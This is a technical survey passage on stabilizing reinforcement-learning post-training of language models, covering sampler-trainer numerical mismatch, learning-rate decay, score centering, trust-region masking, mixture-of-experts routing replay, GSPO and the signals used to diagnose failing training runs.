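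In the experiments of *Beyond Precision*, the mismatch grew during training, although one might expect it to stay roughly constant if it came only from rounding. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems with one update per batch, and its validation accuracy collapsed around step 300 as the mismatch rose. The gradient also grew, even though a model that is fitting its training data should have less left to learn. The researchers took this as a sign that noise increasingly dominated the gradient, and suggested that this noise pushed the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small without any change to the software.

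They argue for a lower learning rate because, for small steps, progress is proportional to the learning rate while the harm from noise is proportional to its square. Halving the rate halves the progress but cuts the harm to a quarter. Using a low rate from the start would waste the early part of the run, when training is safe, so they looked for a warning sign to use in deciding when to lower it.

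The learning-rate schedule is based on answer length. In both trained models, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more around step 100. The upper bound on the gradient error from mismatch between the sampler and the trainer grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The recommended interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the length surge.

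| Model | Length surge | Halving interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| | | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 steps | Collapse delayed |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 steps | Best result |
| | | 204 steps | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so it is only a rough guide for others. An interval that is too short appears safer than one that is too long, because early decay did little harm in either model.

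*Beyond Precision* also tested float16, and the run collapsed much as it had in bfloat16. This conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and prompt sets. The learning-rate schedule stabilized the float16 run. Among several importance-sampling corrections, only token-level truncation prevented the collapse, and most of the others led to a more complete collapse than no correction.

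These findings don't rule out a numerical cause. A lower learning rate changes the weights less over the same number of steps, so it may partly postpone the collapse. Mismatch could also grow because earlier mismatch damaged the policy. The clearest test would be to repeat the 4B run with a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. If the run still collapsed near step 300, the mismatch in the original run would be a symptom of some other problem. If it stayed stable, rounding would be the original cause, even though the learning rate affects how fast the damage grows.

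The number of prompts did not explain the collapse. With a quarter of the prompts, the policy collapsed more slowly than with the full set. With 2.5% of the full set, about 325 prompts, it kept improving for 300 steps, or about 59 passes through those prompts.

### How a small error can grow

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could reconcile the two views. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At some point in an answer, the trainer gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling the first token raises its logit in proportion to 0.5, and sampling the second lowers it in proportion to 0.5. The average change is

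$$0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5=0.1$$

in favour of the first token, although the reward favours neither. The update moves the trainer toward the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights, and if its error persists, it is again ahead of the trainer in the same direction. Supervised fine-tuning has no such loop, because its target is fixed.

More generally, let $s$ be the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for a sampled token, and let $\bar s$ be its average under the sampler's distribution $q$. The average update for a reward $R$ is

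$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s+\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s).$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. The term with $\bar s$ is drift, and it is zero when the sampler and the trainer agree. GRPO's group baseline reduces the drift but does not remove it, because a half-written answer that is going well still has a positive expected advantage. Marek and Ryabinin remove it by subtracting $\bar s$ from $s$ for every token, which they call score centering. In practice, they need only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position, and the correction added less than 1% to the running time.

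One experiment trained a 0.6B model on arithmetic puzzles with a fixed random error added to the sampler's weights, so that its token probabilities differed from the trainer's. Larger errors made training collapse earlier. With truncated importance sampling, training was stable at the lowest error level but collapsed around step 180 at the middle level and around step 40 at the highest. Only runs with score centering avoided collapse at the highest level.

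The benefit again depended on the size of the mismatch in a 30B mixture-of-experts model. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps. When the sampler also stored its record of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached a training accuracy of 52% and truncation reached 51%. When the sampler used a cruder combination of 8-bit and 4-bit integers, score centering reached 30% and truncation 12%, while every other method stayed below 5%.

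These experiments used short answers and deliberately severe mismatch in place of long runs with mild mismatch, and nobody has confirmed that the two behave alike. If they do, drift would explain why some teams find low-precision sampling harmless while others see carefully matched 16-bit runs break down, since a mild error takes more steps to do damage. It would also explain why a lower learning rate helps, because each step changes the weights less.

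Clipping protects poorly against rounding errors. In the 0.6B runs, PPO and DAPO remained stable when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but collapsed when it used 8-bit numbers. Clipping limits how far the policy moves, but rounding errors can exist before the policy has moved at all.

### Trust-region masking

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, a ratio of 900. If the answer is bad, clipping does not limit this ratio, so a numerical error produces a huge update. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing only this token isn't enough, because the rest of the answer follows from it and the sampler and trainer assign different probabilities to that path.

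The method measures the KL divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's next-token distributions at every position, and drops the whole answer if the largest divergence exceeds a limit $\delta$. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence kept training stable, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. The limit on the largest divergence catches isolated errors, and the limit on the average catches many small ones.

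The method comes with a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee is weak in practice. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is

$$T(T-1)\,\delta.$$

With 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. Under additional assumptions about the total mismatch, Li and colleagues reduced the bound to 4.1, which is still more than the maximum reward. The guarantee also requires every answer the policy could write to satisfy the limit, in which case masking removes nothing. They acknowledge this, and say that in practice masking discards harmful updates and reveals when the limit does not hold. They recommend keeping the share of accepted answers above 70%.

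A limit on the largest distance also rejects long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the method rejects 1% of 1,000-token answers but 26% of 30,000-token ones. This could teach the policy to write shorter answers for reasons unrelated to the reward. Li and colleagues propose versions of the limit that adjust for length.

Computing exact KL distances takes a lot of memory because the software must keep the sampler's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin estimate that a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens would need about 20 terabytes. An approximation that uses only the sampled tokens avoids this memory use but can miss differences in the rest of the distribution.

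DPPO, from Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, removes individual tokens instead of whole answers, and selects them by an estimate of how much probability has moved rather than by the ratio. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, while one that goes from 0.9 to 0.7 has a ratio of 0.78 but moves 200 times as much probability. This is a sensible way to limit learning steps, but it did not protect against persistent numerical errors. In the 0.6B runs with random errors, DPPO collapsed around steps 160, 80 and 20 as the error grew.

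### Judging updates by the sampler's performance

Users receive answers from the sampling software, so an improvement that exists only in the trainer is worthless to them. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed making the sampler's policy the thing to improve. If $J$ is the expected reward, $\mu_k$ the sampler's policy after $k$ updates and $\pi_k$ the trainer's policy, the improvement is

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)\big].$$

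The term on the right is the gain of the new trainer policy over the policy that generated the rollouts, which truncated importance sampling is meant to increase. The term on the left is the change from moving the new weights from the trainer to the sampler, which ordinary training does not account for.

MIPU estimates that change after every update. It copies the new weights to the sampler, generates answers to a batch of validation problems, and checks whether the trainer gives relatively more probability to the good answers than the sampler does. If so, the sampler may not have benefited fully from the update. If the estimate is worse than a set tolerance, MIPU restores the previous weights.

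Liang and colleagues tested MIPU with an FP8 sampler. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| Removing mismatched tokens | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| Learning-rate decay | 52.2% | 65.7% |
| MIPU | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Only MIPU stayed stable to the end of training at both sizes. With learning-rate decay, which had worked with a 16-bit sampler in *Beyond Precision*, scores were good for a while and then got worse. Decay may therefore not be enough when the sampler uses a much less precise format than the trainer.

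MIPU's rejection step helped because it was selective. In a control run on the 4B model, rejecting 67% of updates at random did not prevent collapse, whereas rejecting 53.5% according to the estimate did. But without truncated importance sampling, the rejection step lowered the 4B model's average to 62.8%, because few of the proposed updates were good enough to keep. Too strict a tolerance also stalled learning.

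MIPU's main drawback is that every update requires a new set of validation answers. Its estimate is also approximate and does not guarantee improvement. For a 16-bit run, where the mismatch is much smaller, float16 or truncation would probably give most of the benefit with less sampling.

### Choosing a remedy

The first step is to save the sampler's probability for every sampled token and compare it with the trainer's. With one update per batch, this takes no extra pass through the model, because the trainer already computes its own probabilities during the update. These probabilities are also enough to apply truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2, a reasonable default even when the mismatch looks small.

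Float16 is worth trying next if the model's values fit within its range. The collapse in *Beyond Precision* is a reason to keep the correction after the switch. If the mismatch still grows, or answer length suddenly surges, lowering the learning rate is easy and works alongside the other remedies. Rejecting whole answers makes more sense when a few rollouts account for most of the mismatch, as long as the rejected answers aren't mainly the long ones.

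An exact sampler is most useful as a reference. A team can do two training runs of a few hundred steps from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts, one with the exact sampler and one with the ordinary sampler. If only the ordinary run deteriorates, the team can tune its corrections until the two training curves match. If both deteriorate, better agreement between the sampler and the trainer will not fix the problem, and the cause is more likely to be the reward, the prompts or the size of the updates.

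## Training mixture-of-experts models

Rounding errors can do more damage in a mixture-of-experts model because they can change which weights process a token. Most layers of such a model have many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token through a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a common choice for experiments on this problem, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

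### Total and active parameters

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so its active size can be much smaller than its total size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one model that uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token and another that uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion.

Claims about the effect of model size depend on whether a mixture-of-experts model is measured by its total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly four times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-8B, but less than half as many active ones. The square-root rule, which makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of model size, would give it about half the 8B model's learning rate based on total parameters and 1.6 times that rate based on active parameters.

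Active parameters determine the computation per token, but a batch contains enough tokens to reach nearly every expert, so one update can change almost all the weights. Each expert also learns from only a small part of the batch. In each layer, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model sends each token through 6 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each of the 256 experts learns from 2.3% of the tokens, so its gradient is much noisier than one computed from the whole batch.

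Total parameters seem to matter for memorization. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, and that their routing settled early in training, especially when the data repeated often. The experiments used small models trained to predict text, so they don't show that mixture-of-experts models are more likely to diverge in reinforcement learning.

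### How a token reaches a different expert

The router gives each expert $e$ a score $s_e$ and keeps the set $S$ of experts with the highest scores. The layer's output for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of their outputs,

$$y=\sum_{e\in S} g_e\,E_e(x),\qquad g_e=\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j)}.$$

The weights $g_e$ change smoothly with the scores, but membership of $S$ changes abruptly.

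Suppose the router keeps two experts. The sampler computes scores of 2.000 for expert A, 1.001 for B and 1.000 for C, so it uses A and B, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In the trainer, a rounding error raises C's score to 1.002, so C replaces B. The weights barely change, but 27% of the layer's output now comes from a different network.

Suppose the rest of the model gives the token even odds, and that at full weight B's output would raise its log-odds by 2 and C's would lower them by 2. The token then has a probability of 63% in the sampler and 37% in the trainer. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.58, far below the usual clipping limit of 0.8, although no parameter has changed. The switch also changes the input to later layers, which can cause further switches there.

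A weight update can also change which experts the router selects when their scores are nearly tied. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update to the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the effect of the software alone. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang (the sampler) and processed the same text with Megatron (the trainer), using identical weights. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL distance between the sampler and the trainer was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B.

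A mixture-of-experts model can have a mismatch as small as a dense model's. Ma and colleagues separately measured a KL distance of only 0.0004 for Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct. Moonlight has half as many experts per layer as Qwen, and its router computes weights differently, but the measurements don't show which difference matters.

### Replaying the sampler's choices

Rollout Routing Replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced, records the experts the sampler used for every token and makes the trainer use the same ones. If $I_e$ is 1 for the experts the sampler used and 0 for the rest, the trainer's weights become

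$$g_e=\frac{I_e\exp(s_e^{\text{train}})}{\sum_j I_j\exp(s_j^{\text{train}})}.$$

The scores still come from the trainer, so the router keeps learning how to weight the recorded experts. In the example, the trainer would use A and B despite C's higher score. Replay halved the KL distance for Qwen3-30B-A3B, bringing it close to that of the dense model. The share of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two fell from 0.025% to 0.0006%.

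Ma and colleagues tested whether this prevents collapse by training versions of the 30B model on about 100,000 mathematics problems for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole answer.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on instructions | 8 | GRPO | 48.8% | Step 120 |
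| | 8 | GSPO | 66.8% | None |
| | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1% | None |
| | 8 | GSPO with replay | 69.0% | None |
| Fine-tuned on instructions | 1 | GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 |
| | 1 | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 66.2% | Step 105 |
| | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8% | None |
| | 1 | GRPO with both | 70.1% | None |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning | 4 | GSPO | 74.6% | Step 90 |
| | 4 | GRPO with replay | 77.0% | None |

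Plain GRPO collapsed in all six settings where Ma and colleagues tried it. These covered several models and tasks, including software engineering and a second model family. GRPO with replay did not collapse in any of the seven settings where they tried it, though each setting had only one run. Replay increased the time per token by about 3%.

Freezing the router's weights did not help, and the run still collapsed around step 120. A frozen router can still choose different experts because training changes the layers that supply its input. Ma and colleagues take the result as evidence that collapse involves the whole model, not only the router.

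Replay does not always visibly affect learning. *Relax* (2026), a training-system paper, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but reward followed the same curve with and without it. The test may have been too short for mild mismatch to cause harm.

### What replay leaves unsolved

Replay optimizes a slightly different policy from the one users receive, because the finished model chooses its own experts. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, examined when this matters. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the sampler's policy and $e_\mu$ the experts it used, and let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e$ be the experts the trainer would use before and after an update. They split the importance ratio into

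$$\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid e)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid e_\mu)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid e_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid e_\mu)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid e)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid e_{\text{old}})},$$

leaving the prompt and earlier tokens out of the notation. The factor after the equals sign is the training-inference mismatch, and the factor after the multiplication sign is the change caused by updates. Rollout Routing Replay uses $e_\mu$ throughout, which reduces both. An earlier method, vanilla Routing Replay, uses $e_{\text{old}}$ throughout the trainer's calculations. It reduces only the change caused by updates, but it leaves the policy unaltered for the first update on each batch.

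Zheng, Lin and colleagues compared the methods on a 30B model with 4,096 mathematics problems, an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. Each update used 1,024 rollouts. With one update per batch, importance sampling without replay was the most stable and gave the best scores. Rollout replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores. Without importance sampling, training collapsed quickly even with replay.

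With more updates per batch, runs needed both clipping and some form of replay. Vanilla replay worked better with two updates, while rollout replay worked better with four or eight. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that altering the policy does more harm than good when rollouts are fresh, but becomes helpful overall as they grow stale.

By contrast, replay alone was enough in the runs by Ma and colleagues with one update per batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to those runs being short and using a 16-bit sampler. The number format could well matter, because replay matches the choice of experts but leaves rounding errors within them.

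Replay can also prevent an expert from learning. If the trainer's router would now select expert C but the recording contains expert B, C gets no gradient from that token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Router Drift Control* that this can bias the gradient relative to training with the router's own choices. *PR2* (2026) addresses the same problem by predicting how routing will change over the next few updates, so the trainer doesn't have to rely on outdated choices.

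Jin, Wang and colleagues instead let the trainer choose its own experts, and discard the answers whose routing has changed most. For each answer, they compute

$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac12\sum_e\left|u_{l,e}^{\text{sampler}}-u_{l,e}^{\text{train}}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the number of mixture-of-experts layers and $u_{l,e}$ is the share of expert selections in layer $l$ that went to expert $e$. They drop the 8% of answers with the highest scores among answers of similar length. The score misses changes that cancel out. If one token moves from B to C and another moves from C to B, it stays at zero.

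The tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B with an 8-bit sampler. The table shows the average of the best scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. In the asynchronous runs, some rollouts came from older weights.

| Method | 1 update per batch | 16 updates per batch | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.5% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Rollout replay | 70.2% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 75.7% | 66.8% | 59.9% |
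| Truncated importance sampling and filtering | 75.5% | 72.1% | 65.4% |

Filtering made no difference with fresh rollouts but helped with stale ones. In the asynchronous run with replay, reward did not collapse, but validation accuracy declined late in training while the gradient and KL distance rose. The comparison did not include replay combined with truncated importance sampling, so it is unclear whether replay itself or the uncorrected rounding errors caused the decline.

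Some systems pause a long rollout before it is finished, update the weights and then continue. The sampler usually rereads the first part with the new weights, which can change that part's routing. The first part was generated with the old routing, but the second part depends on the new routing, so no single recording is right for both. Ma and colleagues describe three consistent solutions. The trainer can process the two parts separately, which takes more computation. The sampler can repeat the old routing when it rereads, which is complex to build, or it can skip the rereading and continue from its stored calculations, which come from outdated weights.

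### One importance ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues proposed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) as a way to train these models without replay. GRPO computes a separate ratio for every token, so a change of expert can make individual ratios jump. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios in an answer,

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t\log\rho_{i,t}\right),$$

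and maximizes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big).$$

Clipping now applies to the whole answer, and every token in it has the same weight. Averaging brings the ratios so close to 1 that the clipping limits must be very narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it.

If all other tokens have a ratio of 1, a single token with a ratio of 0.58 lowers $s_i$ to 0.99995 in a 10,000-token answer, which stays within the clipping limits. In a 1,000-token answer, the same token lowers $s_i$ to 0.9995, and GSPO clips the whole answer if it was bad. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) similarly warns that extreme tokens can still dominate the ratio for a whole answer.

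With four updates per batch, GSPO trained a 30B model stably without replay and scored higher than GRPO with vanilla replay, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level ratios mostly add noise, because each comes from a single sampled token.

Clipping may matter more than weighting updates by the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting but kept whole-answer clipping, and the learning curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the weighting mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising with such narrow clipping limits, since multiplying an update by a number between 0.9997 and 1.0004 hardly changes it.

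*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's shared ratio also hides differences between tokens when assigning credit, and that conservative limits can slow learning.

GSPO does not remove training-inference mismatch. When the trainer computes both probabilities in the ratio $s_i$ and makes one update per batch, $s_i$ is exactly 1, regardless of the probabilities the sampler used. In the long-reasoning run by Ma and colleagues, which made four updates per batch, GSPO training still collapsed at step 90.

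Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest using the sampler's recorded probabilities directly, because an average over the answer should tolerate small errors. This is doubtful with the usual clipping limits. Ma and colleagues measured a KL distance of 0.0015 per token, so a typical answer would have $s_i\approx0.9985$ before any update, below the lower limit of 0.9997. GSPO would then clip most bad answers immediately and learn mainly from good ones. Wider limits might avoid this, but they would also allow larger policy changes.

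### Why the mismatch grows during training

Software that starts with a small mismatch can develop a much larger one, and neither replay nor GSPO explains why. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, attribute the growth to errors in how much weight each token gets in the objective. Objective-level hacking exploits these errors even if the reward is correct, unlike reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the reward.

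Let $x_t$ be a token's contribution to the objective, which depends on its advantage, and let $c_t$ be the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, as in truncated importance sampling. Sampling from the mismatched policy adds approximately

$$\Delta J\approx\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(x_t,\frac1{c_t}\right)$$

to the intended objective. Tokens that the sampler favours appear too often in the rollouts. If they also tend to have high advantages, training can increase the extra term without solving more problems. Dong and colleagues argue that pursuing this term disrupts the model's token probabilities and widens the mismatch, which strengthens the term further.

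The formula shows that the objective is biased, but not that optimizing it must increase the mismatch. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 problems per batch, 16 rollouts per problem and four updates per batch. Dong and colleagues measured mismatch as the standard deviation of $c_t$ across tokens.

Truncated importance sampling slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. This supports a role for the biased objective, because the correction changes the weights in the loss, not the software. Tightening GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.28 to 0.24 and then 0.20 made the mismatch grow faster, but this result is harder to interpret because a tighter upper limit also tends to lower entropy. Under GSPO, the mismatch did not grow abnormally.

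Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by distorting the token weights in a stable GSPO run. For tokens with a probability below 0.1, they multiplied the contribution by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow in every case, faster with larger multipliers, and performance deteriorated. Setting the weight of these tokens to zero also made the mismatch grow, so the problem was not simply that unlikely tokens counted too much.

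They also multiplied every token's contribution by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which did not cause abnormal growth. The contrast is good evidence that a consistent bias matters more than noise of a similar size, and it fits the drift Marek and Ryabinin described. It does not show that this bias causes every collapse. GSPO's stability in these experiments may also depend on the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, since the GSPO run that collapsed allowed more than 30,000.

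### Dense and mixture-of-experts runs compared

Dong and colleagues repeated their main tests on a dense 7B model. Distorting the token weights also increased its mismatch, so the mechanism is not unique to mixture-of-experts models. In ordinary GRPO runs over the same number of updates, however, mismatch rose by 2% in the dense model (from 0.01059 to 0.01081) and by 88% in the 30B model (from 0.01418 to 0.02664).

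This is the most direct comparison of how mismatch develops in dense and mixture-of-experts models, but the dense model came from a different family, had already learned long reasoning, and was trained on different problems. Other comparisons give less cause for concern about mixture-of-experts models. Those in the MLToolBench and ScaleRL runs showed no extra instability, and in the VeXact tests mismatch damaged both a dense 1.7B model and the 30B mixture-of-experts model.

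The results support the view that routing raises the risk of instability, but they do not establish that total parameter count does. Separating the two effects would require training Qwen3-30B-A3B and dense models from the same family, with about 3 and 30 billion parameters, on the same prompts. If the mixture-of-experts model were less stable than both dense models, its routing would be the likely cause. If it were about as stable as the 30B dense model, total size would be a better explanation.

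### What laboratories do

Developers of large mixture-of-experts models have mostly adopted replay. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls it "Keep Routing" and describes it as crucial for stability. DeepSeek has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, months before Ma and colleagues published their version. The company adapted the same training pipeline for *DeepSeek-V4*, training specialist models with GRPO and then combining them through distillation.

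Several 2026 reports describe similar choices:

| Report | Stabilizing practice |
|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) | Rollout replay, with 8-bit numbers in both sampler and trainer; stores expert choices between an agent's turns |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) | Rollout replay, which it ranks as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) | Rollout replay, plus truncated importance sampling for the remaining numerical mismatch |
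| *GLM-5* (2026) | GRPO with IcePop, which limits the effect of mismatched tokens; repeatable selection in sparse attention |

*GLM-5* describes a similar problem outside expert selection. The model's sparse attention uses only selected earlier tokens, and a near-tie in their scores can change which ones are selected, just as it can change which expert is chosen. When the selection software could give different results for the same input, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps, and entropy also fell. The developers switched to a slightly slower but repeatable operation and froze the part of the model that scores tokens for selection.

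Routing can destabilize pretraining too. *DeepSeek-V4* traces sudden rises in loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Temporarily choosing experts with an older copy of the weights when a spike occurred helped, as did capping extreme values inside the experts, but the paper says the reasons are not fully understood.

Newer models don't necessarily need new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, and reports using a standard optimization procedure. However, a laboratory's account of a successful model is weaker evidence for any one component than a controlled comparison. Because failed runs at this scale are expensive, engineers also try to reproduce faults on small stand-in models.

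For a run with one update per batch, replay is worth adding if mismatch still grows under truncated importance sampling. With several updates per batch, the experiments favour using clipping and replay from the start. Keeping importance sampling alongside replay matters more with an 8-bit sampler. GSPO is an alternative when storing expert choices is impractical, but mismatch still needs to be monitored, as with GRPO.

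## Watching a run and finding the cause of a failure

Overfitting, oversized updates, mismatch, unstable routing and a flawed reward can produce failures that look alike, but each needs a different remedy. Training reward alone is rarely enough to tell them apart, because it is often the last signal to change and sometimes keeps rising while the policy gets worse. Anyone watching a run needs other signals to notice trouble early and a few short tests to find the cause.

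### Signals to log

| Signal | What a change can reveal | Record in published runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the policy earns more | Often moves last; can rise during overfitting or under a flawed reward |
| Held-out reward | Overfitting or lost ability | Fell well before the end of the run on 100 easy counting problems; misses lost variety |
| Spread of rewards within groups | How many groups still produce updates | Vanished in a programming agent's collapse; also shrinks when the policy masters its prompts |
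| Entropy | Answers becoming uniform or random | Fell early in the same collapse; gave a false alarm in another run |
| KL distance | Drift from the starting model | Surged under a flawed reward; missed early damage from mismatch |
| Answer length | Long answers that magnify errors, or empty ones | Tripled about 200 steps before one collapse |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) | Noisy or oversized updates | Rose as the same run approached collapse |
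| Largest gap between sampler and trainer probabilities | Mismatch in a few tokens | Can be large while the average gap is small |

Answer length gave the earliest warning in *Beyond Precision*'s 4B run. The average gap between the sampler and the trainer over whole answers rose only as accuracy collapsed. But answers can also get longer because the policy has learned to reason at greater length, so a surge in length is a reason to check the other signals before stopping the run.

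Shorter answers can be harmless too. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 4,000 steps while its average answer shrank from more than 7,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000. Late in training, the model's entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 with no lasting trend.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, rates entropy as the most predictive signal and suggests intervening when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. No fixed threshold suits every run, however, and a steady decline from a run's usual range is more informative. An entropy of 0.3 would be a drastic fall in the JustRL run, while the policy that Jin and colleagues trained on 17,000 problems ended at 0.118 with good accuracy.

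Even low entropy can be a false alarm. Verma stopped a 30B mixture-of-experts run around step 50 because its entropy was low, although its held-out score had just risen to 0.586. The resumed run reached 0.653 by step 70. The book therefore recommends saving a checkpoint when entropy is low and stopping only if rewards within groups have also become nearly identical and the held-out score is no longer improving.

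Averages can hide a failure that starts in a few tokens. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents whose loss, reward, entropy and average KL distance stayed steady while extreme probability ratios became more common after tool calls. Plotting the 95th percentile of these ratios separately for text after tool calls revealed the growth. The experiments were small and short and did not measure the gap between sampler and trainer, but averages can hide that gap too. If one token in 1,000 has a log-probability that is off by 3 (a factor of about 20 in probability), the average error rises by only 0.003. The 95th percentile would also miss this, so the largest value is worth logging.

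Microsoft also tracked the effective sample size, which for importance weights $w$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

A thousand tokens with a weight of 1 and one token with a weight of 100 together have an effective sample size of only 110. The effective sample size depends on how many tokens go into the calculation, so its trend over a run is more useful than its value at any one step.

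Failures are hard to predict even with good logs. In a study of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 failed training runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures. A KL threshold did better, but the study had also used KL distance to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures. Language models that read the configuration and code did no better than decision trees that used only the curves.

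If one run in ten fails, only about 19% of alarms from the monitor that caught 41% of failures would be correct. Saving a checkpoint and investigating is therefore a better response to an alarm than stopping the run automatically.

### From symptom to first check

| What the run shows | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward holds or rises while held-out reward falls | Too few prompts, or too many rollouts on each | Compare training and held-out scores at several checkpoints |
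| Reward is high, but answers become short, generic or repetitive | Flawed reward | Read rewarded answers, and submit empty ones to the scorer |
| Entropy slides toward zero or keeps climbing while the sampler and trainer agree | Bad update setting | Resume from an earlier checkpoint with one update per batch |
| Reward falls after a healthy period, and the sampler and trainer disagree strongly on some tokens | Training-inference mismatch | Recalculate KL distance with the sampler's recorded probabilities |
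| The same disagreement appears in a mixture-of-experts model, and many expert choices differ | Routing | Compare expert choices on identical text, then replay the sampler's choices |
| Reward stays flat from the start, with no error message | Prompts out of reach, or a software fault | Count groups with differing rewards; check that new weights reach the sampler |

The check for mismatch uses recorded probabilities because the usual KL estimate compares the trainer only with itself. Some disagreement in routing is normal. About 10% of expert choices differed in the ordinary setup that Ma and colleagues measured. When Verma compressed a sampler's weights to 4 bits, the top-ranked expert changed in 31% of routing decisions, even though the router kept its full precision.

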